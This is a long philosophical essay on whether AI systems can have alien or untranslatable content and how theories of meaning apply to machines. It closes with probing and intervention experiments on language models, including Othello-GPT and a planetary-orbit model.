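Richardson's own definition of an alien language does not need it. Someone understands an utterance *indirectly* if they know, believe or perceive that it means a certain thing, and *directly* if they believe or consider that thing on hearing the utterance. People could understand "flurg" indirectly, because they could know that it refers to whatever the angels have in mind, but they might lack the mental abilities to understand it directly. For Richardson, a language is alien if directly understanding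 all of it takes cognitive resources that human languages do not require, or uses familiar resources in a fundamentally different way. For example, a language that can be understood directly only by forming mental images would be alien if no human language required them, even though people can form such images.

The definition has the advantage of depending on how minds work, which people can investigate, and it does not require a theory of propositions. Under the definition, English is not alien even if a language model processes it very differently from a person, because people understand it with ordinary human abilities. To show that a model's English-looking sentences are alien, one would first have to show that they belong to a different language.

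Neither definition covers a predicate that is merely too complicated for people to learn. Eklund excludes it because it is still a predicate. Richardson holds that we can understand a language if we understand its basic types of expression, even if some of its sentences are too long for anyone to take in. Yet if the only accurate description of what was shortening lives had ten thousand clauses, it would help the community little more than an angel's word would. Cappelen and Dever's broader notion of alien content is therefore more useful in practice.

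### Bridging

Translation pairs expressions that have the same content, so people cannot translate a machine's output if no human expression has the same content. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people could instead *bridge* the gap by finding a content of their own that corresponds to the machine's in some useful way.

Similarity is the simplest kind of correspondence. Gottlob Frege thought it unlikely that two speakers attach exactly the same sense to a name, but held that they can communicate if their senses are similar. Contents can also overlap. People might grasp part of a rich machine content, as a description captures part of what a painting shows. If the machine's content is coarser than ours, people could match it with a group of human contents.

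Suppose that the system in the lifespan example picks out 1,000 households, and the closest description people can find is "old houses by the river where somebody works nights". The description fits 900 of those households and 200 others, so about 82 per cent of the households it fits are ones the system picked out. That would be good enough for deciding where to send doctors, but it could mislead anyone looking for the cause, because 100 households have the factor without fitting the description.

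Where machine and human contents neither resemble each other nor overlap, people need another way to connect them. Cappelen and Dever find examples in disagreements among philosophers about what content is. *Expressivists* hold that certain utterances express a state of mind and do not describe anything. The easiest case is "ouch", which expresses pain but is not true or false, so no statement translates it. A listener can still move from "ouch" to the statement "I am in pain", which reports what the speaker expressed. The two differ in content, but the report tells the listener enough to respond sensibly.

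Their other example is Lewis's theory of *centred worlds*, on which the content of a thought is a property that the thinker attributes to himself or herself. If Ana and Ben each say "I am hungry", both express the property of being hungry. On a more common theory, contents are propositions, so Ana expresses the proposition that Ana is hungry and Ben expresses a different one about Ben. Properties are not true or false, whereas propositions are, so followers of the two theories cannot translate each other's contents. They can still use a rule to move between them:

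- When a speaker A attributes a property P to himself or herself, the corresponding proposition is that A has P.
- For any proposition p, the corresponding property is that of living in a world where p is true.

Cappelen and Dever call the result "communication*". The asterisk marks something that works much like communication although the two sides do not share contents.

The rule works because the two kinds of content play the same role in explaining what people do, such as why Ana goes to the kitchen. Cappelen and Dever therefore suggest looking for the role that a machine's contents play, and then for human contents that could play the same role. This will often be much harder than in their examples, where everyone is human and has the same reasons to eat. The lifespan system is a fairly easy case because people know what it is supposed to find. The map-maker would be much harder unless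 people knew what its maps helped it to do.

How closely a bridging concept must match the human one depends on its purpose. Cappelen and Dever discuss Isaac Asimov's fictional law that no robot may injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. If an AI system has no concept of injury or harm, nobody can give it this rule directly. People could look for a concept the system does have that depends on facts about human flourishing, and use it to state the rule. But if that concept covered broken bones and not addiction, the rule would permit a great deal of harm, even if the concept matched ours in most cases.

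### Integration and two kinds of deference

People could also try to acquire the machine's content, which Cappelen and Dever call *integration*. Suppose a red light on an AI system flashes whenever the system detects its new category, and people introduce the word "gloobish" for that category. They could rely on the system in two ways to give the word its meaning.

With *semantic deference*, reliance on the AI system is part of what the word means, so "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". With *metasemantic deference*, the reliance only explains how the word gets its meaning. If the system picks out a property P, "gloobish" means P, and neither the system nor its light is part of that meaning.

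If the engineers had made the light flash for smoke instead, smoky rooms would have been gloobish under semantic deference. Under metasemantic deference they would not, because our word means P, and changing what the light detects would not give smoky rooms P.

Semantic deference is easy but achieves little. Cappelen and Dever imagine introducing "iliadic" to mean whatever certain words from the opening of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. Someone who knew no Greek could use the new word but would gain nothing beyond what quoting the Greek provides. Metasemantic deference would bring the content itself into our language, as deference to experts does for Putnam's "elm".

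It is less clear that people can defer to a machine in this way. Deference may involve thinking that somebody knows more than we do, and an AI system may not know anything. Even if people can defer to it, their deference may not pass on meaning as it does between humans. Cappelen and Dever conclude that the difficulty depends on where the machine's contents come from. If they come from causal interaction with other users of its language, people could acquire them by interacting with the system for long enough. If they depend on conventions of truthfulness and trust, integration may be impossible, because the system may be unable to take part in such conventions.

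Even if deference succeeded, a doctor who had borrowed "gloobish" would still have to consult the system to find out which patients were gloobish. In Richardson's terms, the doctor might understand the word only indirectly. If the doctor studied many cases and began to sort new ones as the system did, that would be some evidence that the doctor had acquired the category and not just a word for it.

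### Whether anything untranslatable could be a language

A sceptic might say that there is no gap to bridge and there are no new contents to acquire, because any evidence that we cannot translate something is also evidence that it is not language. Davidson (1974) considered this short argument in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* and found it unsatisfactory because it does little more than make translatability part of the definition of a language. He thought the conclusion was true but needed a proper argument.

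Davidson began by arguing that speaking takes many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, which we can hardly attribute to someone whose words we cannot translate. He then asked whether anything besides translation could show that an activity was language. One suggestion is that a language organises the world. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so to say that a language organises the world differently, we must be able to identify the things it organises. We would then already share many concepts with its speakers.

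Another suggestion is that a language contains sentences or theories that fit the evidence. Davidson argued that to fit all possible evidence is to be true, so an alien language would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He thought we have no grasp of truth in another language apart from translation. For example, we explain that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and the words "snow is white" translate the German.

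None of this counts against the lifespan example. Davidson accepted that one language may have predicates with no match in another, and that we can make sense of such mismatches if we can translate most of the rest. We know what patients, birds and weather are, so we can understand the claim that the system groups them in a way we have no word for. His argument was against the idea of a language we could not translate at all, such as the map-maker's after it has changed all its methods.

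Cappelen and Dever make two replies on behalf of such cases. First, they argue that we might recognise an activity as intelligent classification and still find that none of our categories matches it. This is plausible for a few categories, but less so as the things being classified become harder to identify. Second, they point out that Davidson's method of interpretation requires beliefs and desires, or at least rational action, which many AI systems may lack. If the method cannot start, its failure does not show that a system has no content. Davidson could answer that a system without beliefs has no language. But teleosemanticists allow a beaver's splash to have content without anything like human speech, so his argument does not exclude alien content in a machine's internal states. The second reply would not cover ChatGPT if it has the beliefs and desires that Cappelen and Dever attribute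 to it in *Going Whole Hog*.

Sankey's *In defence of untranslatability* (1990) objects that understanding does not require translation. Bilingual people do not translate everything they hear into their first language, and small children have no earlier language to translate into. People can also recognise a code before they have broken it, or a fragment of a dead language before anyone can read it. Sankey adds that Davidson confuses what makes something a language with how we could tell that it is one. The lack of a test for a wholly untranslatable language would not show that the idea was meaningless or that no such language existed.

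The point about bilingual speakers supports integration, since it shows how people might learn what they cannot translate. It does not help with contents that humans cannot acquire. Sankey's point about codes is more useful there, but we recognise codes partly because we know that people make them, and why. Our position with AI systems is similar in one respect, since people built them, know what they built them for, and can experiment on them.

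Such experiments bear on another of Davidson's examples. He imagined that we could translate Saturnian into English and that Saturnian speakers could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but that nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were really translating. With machines, we could at least test whether one system was passing information to another, without translating its signals. Suppose the lifespan system sends signals to a second system that has no other access to its results. If the second system picks out the same households, but cannot do so when engineers scramble the signals, then the signals carry information about those households and the second system uses it. Davidson would still deny that this amounted to language, and a teleosemanticist would also ask whether training had selected the signals for this purpose.

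Shane Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* also applies Davidson's argument to language models, using it against M. Beatrice Fazi's view that the models build coherent worlds closed in on themselves. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi maintains that a model constructs "a representational world within" and does not refer to the world outside. Davidson's argument is a problem for a world wholly cut off from ours, but it allows for local differences. A model that learned from human writing and answers questions we can understand is much more likely to differ from us locally than completely.

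The argument about truth does not directly apply to a language without truth conditions, because nobody claims that its sentences are true. But anyone who thinks a machine could have such a language cannot use truth to explain why its outputs are descriptions and not just signals that affect what other systems do. They need another account of what makes a state or an output count as having content.

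## How far the concept of meaning can be extended

Anyone who broadens the concept of meaning to fit machines risks changing the subject. If we decided to call a book's weight its "meaning", we could truthfully say that some books mean more than others, but we would no longer be talking about meaning. Cappelen and Dever face this risk when they suggest that machines could have an *alien metasemantics*, a way of acquiring content that differs from the ways humans acquire it. In their 2021 book, they tried to make theories of human content abstract enough to cover machines too. By 2024, they thought that machines might become so different from us that no single theory of this kind could cover both.

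### Whether meaning had to work the way it does

Cappelen and Dever argue that the facts that fix meaning could have been different. Kripke's argument about Gödel and Schmidt, for example, relies on how we happen to judge such cases. Suppose another community learned that Schmidt had proved the theorem and concluded that they had been talking about Schmidt all along. Suppose also that they never deferred to experts about words such as "elm". An internalist theory would then fit their language better than Kripke's or Putnam's.

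Within a single community, different kinds of expressions may also get their meaning from different kinds of facts. Names might get their meaning from causal chains, "and" from its role in reasoning, and expressions in a programming language such as C++ in some other way.

Eklund agrees that people could have used words very differently, but points out that externalism might still be a necessary truth. Perhaps no creature can have thoughts or meaningful words unless it is connected to its surroundings in the right way. Once it is, its internal states might determine which of its words share a meaning. In the other community, "water" might apply to both H2O and XYZ because it applies to whatever fits a certain description. But the words in that description would still need some connection with the world.

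Cappelen and Dever can accept Eklund's suggestion, because they need only the details of how meaning depends on surroundings to vary, which Eklund allows is possible. But if the suggestion is right, no metasemantics could rest entirely on what is inside the machine, and this limits how alien a metasemantics could be.

### A web archive and "snow is white"

Most theories of human meaning need some adjustment before they fit machines. If the meaning of a sentence depends on the speaker's intentions and the machine has none, the programmers' intentions might take their place. If meaning depends on what makes the best sense of a creature's perceptions and actions, the machine's inputs and outputs might replace those. These replacements still resemble their human counterparts.

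Cappelen and Dever also suggest that what an AI system means could depend on something with no obvious human counterpart. GPT-3 learned from a huge amount of text supplied by Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages. What GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might therefore depend on how Common Crawl's algorithms extract and store the text of websites, perhaps in a way we cannot fully understand.

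They give no details, and it is hard to see how this would work. Suppose two archives hold the same sentences but compress their files differently, and the models trained on them end up with identical weights. It would be strange if the compression made the models mean different things by "snow is white". Extraction could matter more. If one archive dropped every photo caption, a model trained on it would miss many sentences in which people describe what they can see. But existing theories can explain why that matters, since the model would lose some of its causal links with snow and some of the word's connections with other words. Anyone who thinks the archive's algorithms themselves fix meaning has to explain why those algorithms do more than determine which text the model receives.

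Even if the suggestion were correct, GPT-3 might still mean that snow is white. Alien content and alien metasemantics are independent, so there are four possible combinations:

| | Familiar way of having content | Alien way of having content |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar content** | A person says that snow is white. | GPT-3 means that snow is white because of how Common Crawl stores text. |
| **Alien content** | Training selects an internal state because it tracks a cause of early death that no human phrase describes. | A system that guides the economy has contents of an unfamiliar kind because of games it plays with other systems. |

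A strange origin is therefore no proof that people cannot translate what a machine produces.

### The pet rock and the recession

If meaning can arise in unfamiliar ways, it may seem that anything could mean anything. Cappelen and Dever imagine that Alex claims a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions, belongs to no causal chain of uses, and does nothing that anybody could interpret as speech. Alex replies that these requirements come from theories about people, that rocks get their content differently, and that this one says that it's snowing because of a cluster of quartz crystals on its upper left.

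Alex has already accepted that the rock fits no human theory, so Beth cannot answer by repeating it. She needs a reason to think that the position of some crystals is the wrong kind of fact to produce content.

The concept of meaning can be compared with the concept of a recession. A country's recession can consist in high unemployment and stagnant wages. Creatures without banks, jobs or money could also have recessions, because a change in how they barter might slow their economic growth. But their recession could not consist in their all needing haircuts. We can tell these cases apart because we know that a recession is a slowdown in economic growth.

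If content consists of truth conditions, a theory of how something comes to have content must explain how it comes to have one truth condition rather than another. Theories of human meaning try to do this, for instance by appealing to the different ways people respond to different situations. The crystals in a rock stay where they are whether or not it snows, so their position does not explain why the rock would mean something about snow rather than about something else.

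This answer works only if we know what content is. It would not help with a machine whose contents had no truth conditions, because we could not check whether its supposed metasemantics explained those contents.

### A machine that guides the economy

To solve this, Cappelen and Dever look at what content is for. Causal chains suit names, for example, because people use names to pass on information about distant things that they can track only imperfectly. If a speaker's descriptions fixed what a name referred to, names would be less useful for this.

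They apply the idea to an imaginary AI system that helps guide the global economy. The content of each output is supposedly a probability distribution over sets of strategies for certain games. One output might give a probability of 0.7 to strategies in which traders sell early and 0.3 to strategies in which they wait. The outputs have these contents because of the simulated games that the system plays, both internally and with other AI systems, and the way major stock market indices usually react to its outputs.

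These facts may connect the outputs with the distributions, but that connection alone does not make the distributions contents. Cappelen and Dever point out that content lets us assess people's actions and changes of mind as rational or irrational. The economic system does not act or revise beliefs as people do, but we can assess it by what it was designed to do. It does well if it guides the economy well and adjusts itself internally to spot opportunities to do so. The distributions count as contents if attributing them makes the best sense of the system as something that can succeed or fail in these ways.

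In general, a new metasemantics must explain how the contents it assigns can play the theoretical role of content. Alex's rock fails this test because supposing that its crystals mean that it's snowing doesn't make anything about the rock easier to explain or assess.

For a thing to have content, attributing content to it must improve people's assessment of it. Being assessable is not enough, since engineers can assess how well a bridge carries traffic, and its girders have no content. Suppose the economic system assigns a probability of 0.9 to traders waiting, but they sell early and its guidance fails for that reason. The distribution then helps to explain the failure as a mistake about traders. If engineers could explain every success and failure equally well without the distributions, calling them contents would add nothing.

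The test also does not determine how much of the role of human content a state must fill. The contents of human mental states help us explain actions, assess rationality and change other people's beliefs. If a machine's states only helped us explain its actions, the facts about the machine might not settle whether those states had content, and we would have to decide how broadly to use the word "content".

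### Shared ways of life

What content does for us depends on what we are like. People perceive things, keep track of particular objects over time, exchange information, and act on evidence. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Cappelen and Dever read him as meaning that a lion's way of life is too different from ours, but they are fairly optimistic about lions, which resemble us in many of the relevant ways. They expect much more difficulty with the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which has no obvious goals or states that track the world.

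In some respects, they think, AI systems are less like us than lions are, because they plausibly lack beliefs, desires, fears and direct control of a body. In others they are more like us than our pets are. They contain neural networks and can sort tumours or applicants for credit into categories that people use. Cappelen and Dever therefore call them "fundamentally different, but not alien". (In *Going Whole Hog*, they credit ChatGPT with beliefs and desires, which would make it less different still.)

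The shared purposes support this verdict better than the shared machinery does. Brains also depend on hormones and neurotransmitters, as Cappelen and Dever acknowledge, and similar wiring does not show that two systems' states have similar functions. But a network that separates malignant from benign tumours draws a distinction that doctors already draw for the same purpose, so they can use its output much as they would use a colleague's opinion. This similarity would shrink if a system began to redesign its own methods and goals.

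Appealing to shared purposes may not resolve every case. If the role of content involves knowledge and machines cannot know anything, one could consider what users learn from the machine, as Cappelen and Dever did in 2021. They now add that human knowledge might be one instance of a more general kind of state that tracks evidence, and that machines might have a different instance of it.

### Whether the explanations go on for ever

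Some machines might have nothing like action or the use of evidence. Cappelen and Dever would not yet conclude that these machines had no content. They would first ask why action and evidence matter to content, and then look for something in the machine that matters for the same reason. This leads to a series of levels:

1. The name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle.
2. It does so because he stands at the start of the causal chain that leads to our use of it.
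3. The causal chain settles this because people use names to pass on information about distant things.
4. A further theory would explain why that use of names should settle how they refer, and so on.

In their 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever "endorse this endless hierarchy of theorizing", with the reservation that humans can follow it only so far.

Eklund objects that if each level determines the one below, then the fact that "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle depends on something, this dependence depends on something else, and so on without end. Many philosophers hold that no chain of dependence can be endless. Eklund adds that one may well doubt this chain even if one accepts endless chains in general.

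Eklund's alternative needs only one level. A *general* metasemantics would state what determines the meaning of any expression in any language, while a *specific* one would cover a narrower range, such as human names. The general theory does not make the specific one true, just as the fact that all metals conduct electricity does not make copper conduct it. On this view, the principle that the right interpretation maximises knowledge is a very general theory of meaning, from which more specific ones follow. Eklund adds that the Swampman thought experiment had already shown philosophers, without any help from AI, that they lacked a general theory.

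Cappelen and Dever anticipate part of this. They consider a single theory on which a name with a certain causal history has one content and a connective with a certain role in reasoning has another. They suspect that such a theory would differ from their own view largely in terminology, but worry that it could hide useful generalisations about each kind of case.

A general theory that was only a list would have a worse problem, because Alex could add a line about rocks and crystals to it. Excluding rocks requires an explanation of why all the items on the list are ways of having meaning, and Cappelen and Dever look for that explanation in the function of content. But the explanation does not have to be at a higher level. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, and we do not need an endless series of facts to say so. Similarly, one could say that a causal chain fixes the reference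 of a name where people use names to pass on information. Cappelen and Dever mention this way of understanding their higher level and remain neutral about it.

Their project therefore doesn't need the hierarchy. Without it, they can still compare machines with people by asking whether a machine's states do the job of content. They would lose only the option of moving to another level whenever the comparison failed. That would be an improvement, because a failed comparison could then justify concluding that a machine had no content. They already allow that this conclusion could be correct for machines that differ enough from us.

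### Stretching belief instead of meaning

David Chalmers proposes a different kind of extension in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, broadening the attitudes that a system can have towards contents. To understand a machine, we need to know which propositions it represents, as well as which concepts are active in it. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, it may be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. We also need to know its attitude towards each proposition. A credit-scoring system might represent that a certain group is often refused loans, and it matters a great deal whether this is part of its model of the world or its goal.

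Chalmers's *generalised propositional attitudes* are broader than belief and desire. They include attitudes that everyday psychology has no name for, and their propositions need not be structured like sentences. A mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings counts, because it can be accurate or inaccurate. Even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Chalmers would also include propositions that no human sentence expresses, and people might have to invent a notation for them.

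He accepts that this is partly a matter of stipulation. There may be several notions of belief, and a dispute about which of them is *really* belief would be at least partly verbal. If "belief" turned out to apply only to creatures with human psychology, people could engineer a wider concept that also covered Martians and machines. In his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers similarly describes chatbots as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) explains that Chalmers defines quasi-belief the way an interpretationist defines belief, but doesn't offer it as a theory of what belief is.

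Chalmers openly stipulates a new concept, so he avoids the charge of changing the subject without admitting it. The new concept is still close to the old one, because he keeps the principle that a system tends to do what would achieve its goals if its model of the world were right. A pet rock has no goals and does nothing, so it does not qualify, but a thermostat does. Someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT believes what it writes will therefore learn little from hearing that it has a kind of state that thermostats also have.

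The proposal also does not explain what gives these attitudes their contents. Chalmers looks to existing theories for that, particularly those based on the information a state carries and how a system uses it. The proposal therefore supplements a metasemantics for machines but does not replace it.

### Four demands, and the question of what has the content

Coelho Mollo and Millière, who applied a theory of animal representation to language models, now say that the best theory for neural networks may turn out to be substantially different. Whatever form it takes, they think it should do four things:

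- distinguish genuine content from mere correlation;
- explain how a state can be wrong;
- identify which internal states are the vehicles of content;
- help to predict what will happen when researchers alter those states.

These demands make the idea of a theoretical job more precise, and researchers can test some of them. The suggestion about Common Crawl meets none of them as it stands. For example, it does not identify a state inside GPT-3 that is about snow, or predict what GPT-3 would write if somebody changed that state. The account of the economic system handles error better, but it also does not identify which internal states carry the probabilities.

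The demands are not very restrictive, however, since the metal strip in an old-fashioned thermostat meets them. The strip bends with the temperature and switches the heating on. It can stick and give a false reading, and anyone who bends it by hand can predict the result. Coelho Mollo and Millière might accept that the strip has content, since they do not think content requires a mind. Because the demands concern internal states, they cannot show that a chatbot's sentences lack derived meaning.

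The vehicle is harder to identify in an *agentic* system, in which one or more language models work with external memory, search tools and programs. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use over time. They suggest that a theory may have to be modular, so that components can acquire content in different ways.

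Suppose an AI travel agent consists of a language model, a file of notes and a booking program. The program records a flight on 4 May as "4/5" in the file, the model reads this as 5 April, and the system books a hotel for the wrong night. On a modular theory, we can say that the note was correct and the model misread it. But to say that the system as a whole took the flight to be on 5 April, we also need a theory of how its parts' contents combine.

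*Agentic Large Language Models* describes such additions as moving cognition from the model to the system, and notes that all evidence so far about internal representations and mechanisms concerns models on their own. Findings about a model's activations may therefore miss contents that belong to the larger system. The line between internalism and externalism also becomes less clear, since Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether a database that a system regularly consults is inside or outside it.

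Chalmers offers another candidate for the bearer, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He argues that we talk to this entity rather than to the model or the hardware. The same model may be talking to thousands of people, only one of whom has told it that Lucie has paid off her debts. If anything has the quasi-belief that she has paid, it is the AI participant in that conversation, not the model that all the conversations share.

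### Whether one can leave the theory of meaning open

Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that we can decide whether language models take part in language without first settling what meaning is. On this view, theories of meaning share the core idea that people use language to coordinate what they do and believe. Participants respond appropriately to what others say, repair misunderstandings and correct mistakes. If someone asks a chatbot what Paris is known for, gets an answer about the Louvre, and explains that they meant Paris, Texas, the chatbot can apologise and describe the Texan town. Leighton would add intentions, causal links and selected functions to this core only where they help to explain something.

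Leighton borrows a distinction from the philosopher Huw Price. A sentence has an inferential role if it supports some claims and conflicts with others, as "The cat is on the mat" conflicts with "The cat is outside". It also represents the environment if its correctness depends on how things are. Leighton holds that models' outputs clearly have an inferential role. Whether they also represent the environment depends on which theory one accepts. On the minimal version of the view, it is enough that people are *entitled* to treat the outputs as being about the world. This entitlement requires a practice in which anyone can challenge a claim, observations count against it, and people withdraw it when it proves wrong.

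Because meaning requires entitlement, a community cannot give something meaning just by treating it as meaningful. If Alex's neighbours relied on the rock for weather reports, they would have to stop on the first dry day, because the rock would still count as a report of snow.

But the common core is less neutral than Leighton suggests. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that a model's output supports or conflicts with anything, since a string without a meaning has no logical consequences. We can say that "Paris is the capital of France" implies that Paris is in France only if we already take the sentence to mean something. Leighton also presents the claim that the models have no beliefs or intentions as widely agreed, but Cappelen and Dever reject it for ChatGPT.

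Leighton's distinction between two kinds of participant is more useful. A *norm-sensitive* system adjusts its output to the norms of a practice, for instance by changing "Sydney" to "Canberra" when a user corrects it about Australia's capital. A *norm-responsible* speaker also recognises a claim as their own commitment and feels bound to defend it or take it back. Leighton thinks current models are only norm-sensitive, because a model may repeat the mistake in the next conversation, or argue for opposite conclusions in two conversations without any pressure to reconcile them. This evidence is weaker if the participant is the entity tied to a single conversation, as Chalmers proposes, because the two conversations would then have different participants, and nobody expects one person to answer for what another said.

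## Do language models represent the world or only text?

A chatbot's words could be about Paris even if nothing inside the chatbot is. Theories of content therefore differ on how much what is inside a network matters, and those that give it a role make different predictions about what researchers will find there.

| View | What it predicts about the inside of a language model |
|---|---|
| Borrowed reference | Nothing specific, because words refer through their history |
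| Teleosemantics | Some states carry information about the world, later layers use it, and training kept the states for that reason |
| Conceptual role | Internal states relate to each other as the matching concepts do |
| Interpretationism based on behaviour alone | Nothing specific |
| Interpretationism based on all the physical facts | An organised way of working out answers, and no stored list of them |
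| Scepticism about understanding | States that track how words occur together explain what the model does at least as well as states that track what words mean |

Cappelen and Dever's argument from ChatGPT's conversation also doesn't depend on evidence from inside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that if representing something only requires carrying information about it, nothing special stops a language model from representing the world. Most theories require more than that, so the experiments have to test for more than information.

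### Singular and plural

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding turns requirements for representation that many philosophers share into tests on a network. For Harding, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

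Suppose a model has read "The man with the children" and has to predict the next word. The verb should be singular because the subject is "man", although the nearest noun is plural. To find out whether the activations carry information about this, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier. It receives the activations but not the sentence, and it guesses whether the subject is singular or plural. They then test it on new sentences. The result gives a lower limit on the information:

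information ≥ *H* − *L*,

where *H* is the uncertainty about the subject's number before anyone looks at the activations, and *L* is the probe's average loss. If half of the subjects are singular, *H* is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.1 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about number. A very powerful probe might simply memorise the right answers. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the labels at random and seeing whether the same kind of probe can learn those too.

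The model might carry the information without using it. To test for use, researchers remove only the information about grammatical number from the activations. If the model had given "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent, it should now give each about 50 per cent. A change to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were" would not be evidence that it used information about number, because the singular verb would still be the more probable one. An even split between "is" and "are" could also occur because the intervention damaged the information about which noun is the subject. Harding therefore recommends training probes for other properties as well, and checking that their readings stay roughly the same after the intervention.

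The test for error works in the opposite direction. If the model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", it may have a state that wrongly marks the subject as singular, or the state may be right and a later layer may have produced the wrong verb. Researchers can correct the state to plural, again leaving the rest alone. If the model then writes "are", the false state explains the mistake. If the probe already read "plural", the mistake arose in a later layer. Harding's own example is a model that classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb.

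*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects that such a state is wrong only by the researchers' standards, not "by its own lights", because a model that predicts the next words well seems to be doing nothing wrong. If enough people write "the keys to the cabinet is", a model that predicts "is" has predicted the text correctly. Harding avoids this problem by letting researchers specify the task, which makes representation relative to the task they choose. *Representation in large language models* (2025) prefers an account without this relativity. It drops the condition about error, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. Harding's tests are useful on either account, since they can locate the cause of a mistake once someone has said what counts as one. Teleosemanticists would look to the training history for that standard.

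### A network that never saw the board

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square where a player can place a disc. It learned to predict the next word in each game, but was given no information about the rules or the shape of the board.

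The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. It had not memorised the games, since the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and retrained the model.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified roughly a quarter. To test whether the model used this information, they altered its activations until the probe classified one square's disc as the other colour, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards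 that no legal game can produce, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

These successful probes were fairly complex. Simple linear ones, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels caused this poor performance. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for the colour labels. Adding a single vector to the activations in each layer was enough to flip a disc, and reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

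This partly answers the worry that researchers merely supply the labels for what they find. They supplied "black" and "white", but the network's activations fitted a different pair of labels much better. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to larger models by training seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA and Qwen. They found that the models recovered the layout of the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy and learned very similar features for it.

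Othello is less helpful for deciding whether models represent the world or only text. The list of moves determines the board, so a sceptic can say that the model represents a summary of the list. The impossible boards count against the simplest version of this reply, because no list of legal moves leads to them. But the game offers no case where the text misdescribes the board, which is the case that matters for a model trained on human writing.

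### Rules of thumb

It is also unclear how much of the board the network relies on. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that got all the squares right with the first that got all the legal moves right. From about the thirtieth move, the model often computed the legal moves before the full board. It may need less than the whole board at that stage, since most empty squares are becoming legal moves. It still used the board, because interventions late in the game left only 0.112 errors on average.

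Researchers who examined Othello-GPT's individual units in 2024 concluded that it probably works out the board from a large collection of local rules. One unit, for example, applies roughly this rule: if somebody has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The unit doesn't apply the rule to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes gives the wrong answer, which later layers correct.

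A network that uses such rules can still represent the board. The rules describe how it arrives at a state, which is a separate question from what the state is about. A sailor who estimates distance by rules of thumb still has an estimate of distance. However, the finding weakens the claim that the network has discovered the rules of Othello, and gives reason to expect failures in situations where the local rules no longer work together.

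Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for such failures by giving trained networks new tasks. They reasoned that when a network has only a few examples of a task, its predictions should draw on what it has learned about the structure behind its data. For Othello, they randomly labelled every possible board 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small sample of games, and checked its predictions for other games. If the network relies on the board, it should make the same prediction for two games that lead to the same board, and often different predictions for games that lead to different boards.

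On the first measure, where 1 is perfect, the kind of network used in language models scored 0.703 after learning Othello and 0.708 without learning it. Four other kinds of network improved on this measure. Learning the game made all five worse on the second measure, meaning that they treated different boards as more alike, especially when the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

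Li's and Vafa's results are compatible. A network can carry information about the board and use it to predict moves without using it to learn something else. But Vafa's results make it less certain what the network's states represent. Training rewarded legal moves, so a state that groups boards by their legal moves could represent which moves are legal rather than the board itself. It is similarly uncertain whether the frog's signal represents a fly or food.

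### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' other main test concerns physical law. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that grows with the masses of two bodies and falls with the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

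They then trained it further to state the force on each planet. Its answers for our own solar system were poor, even after it had seen 1 per cent of the true forces. To find the law behind such answers, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of simulated galaxies. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses, so it did not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

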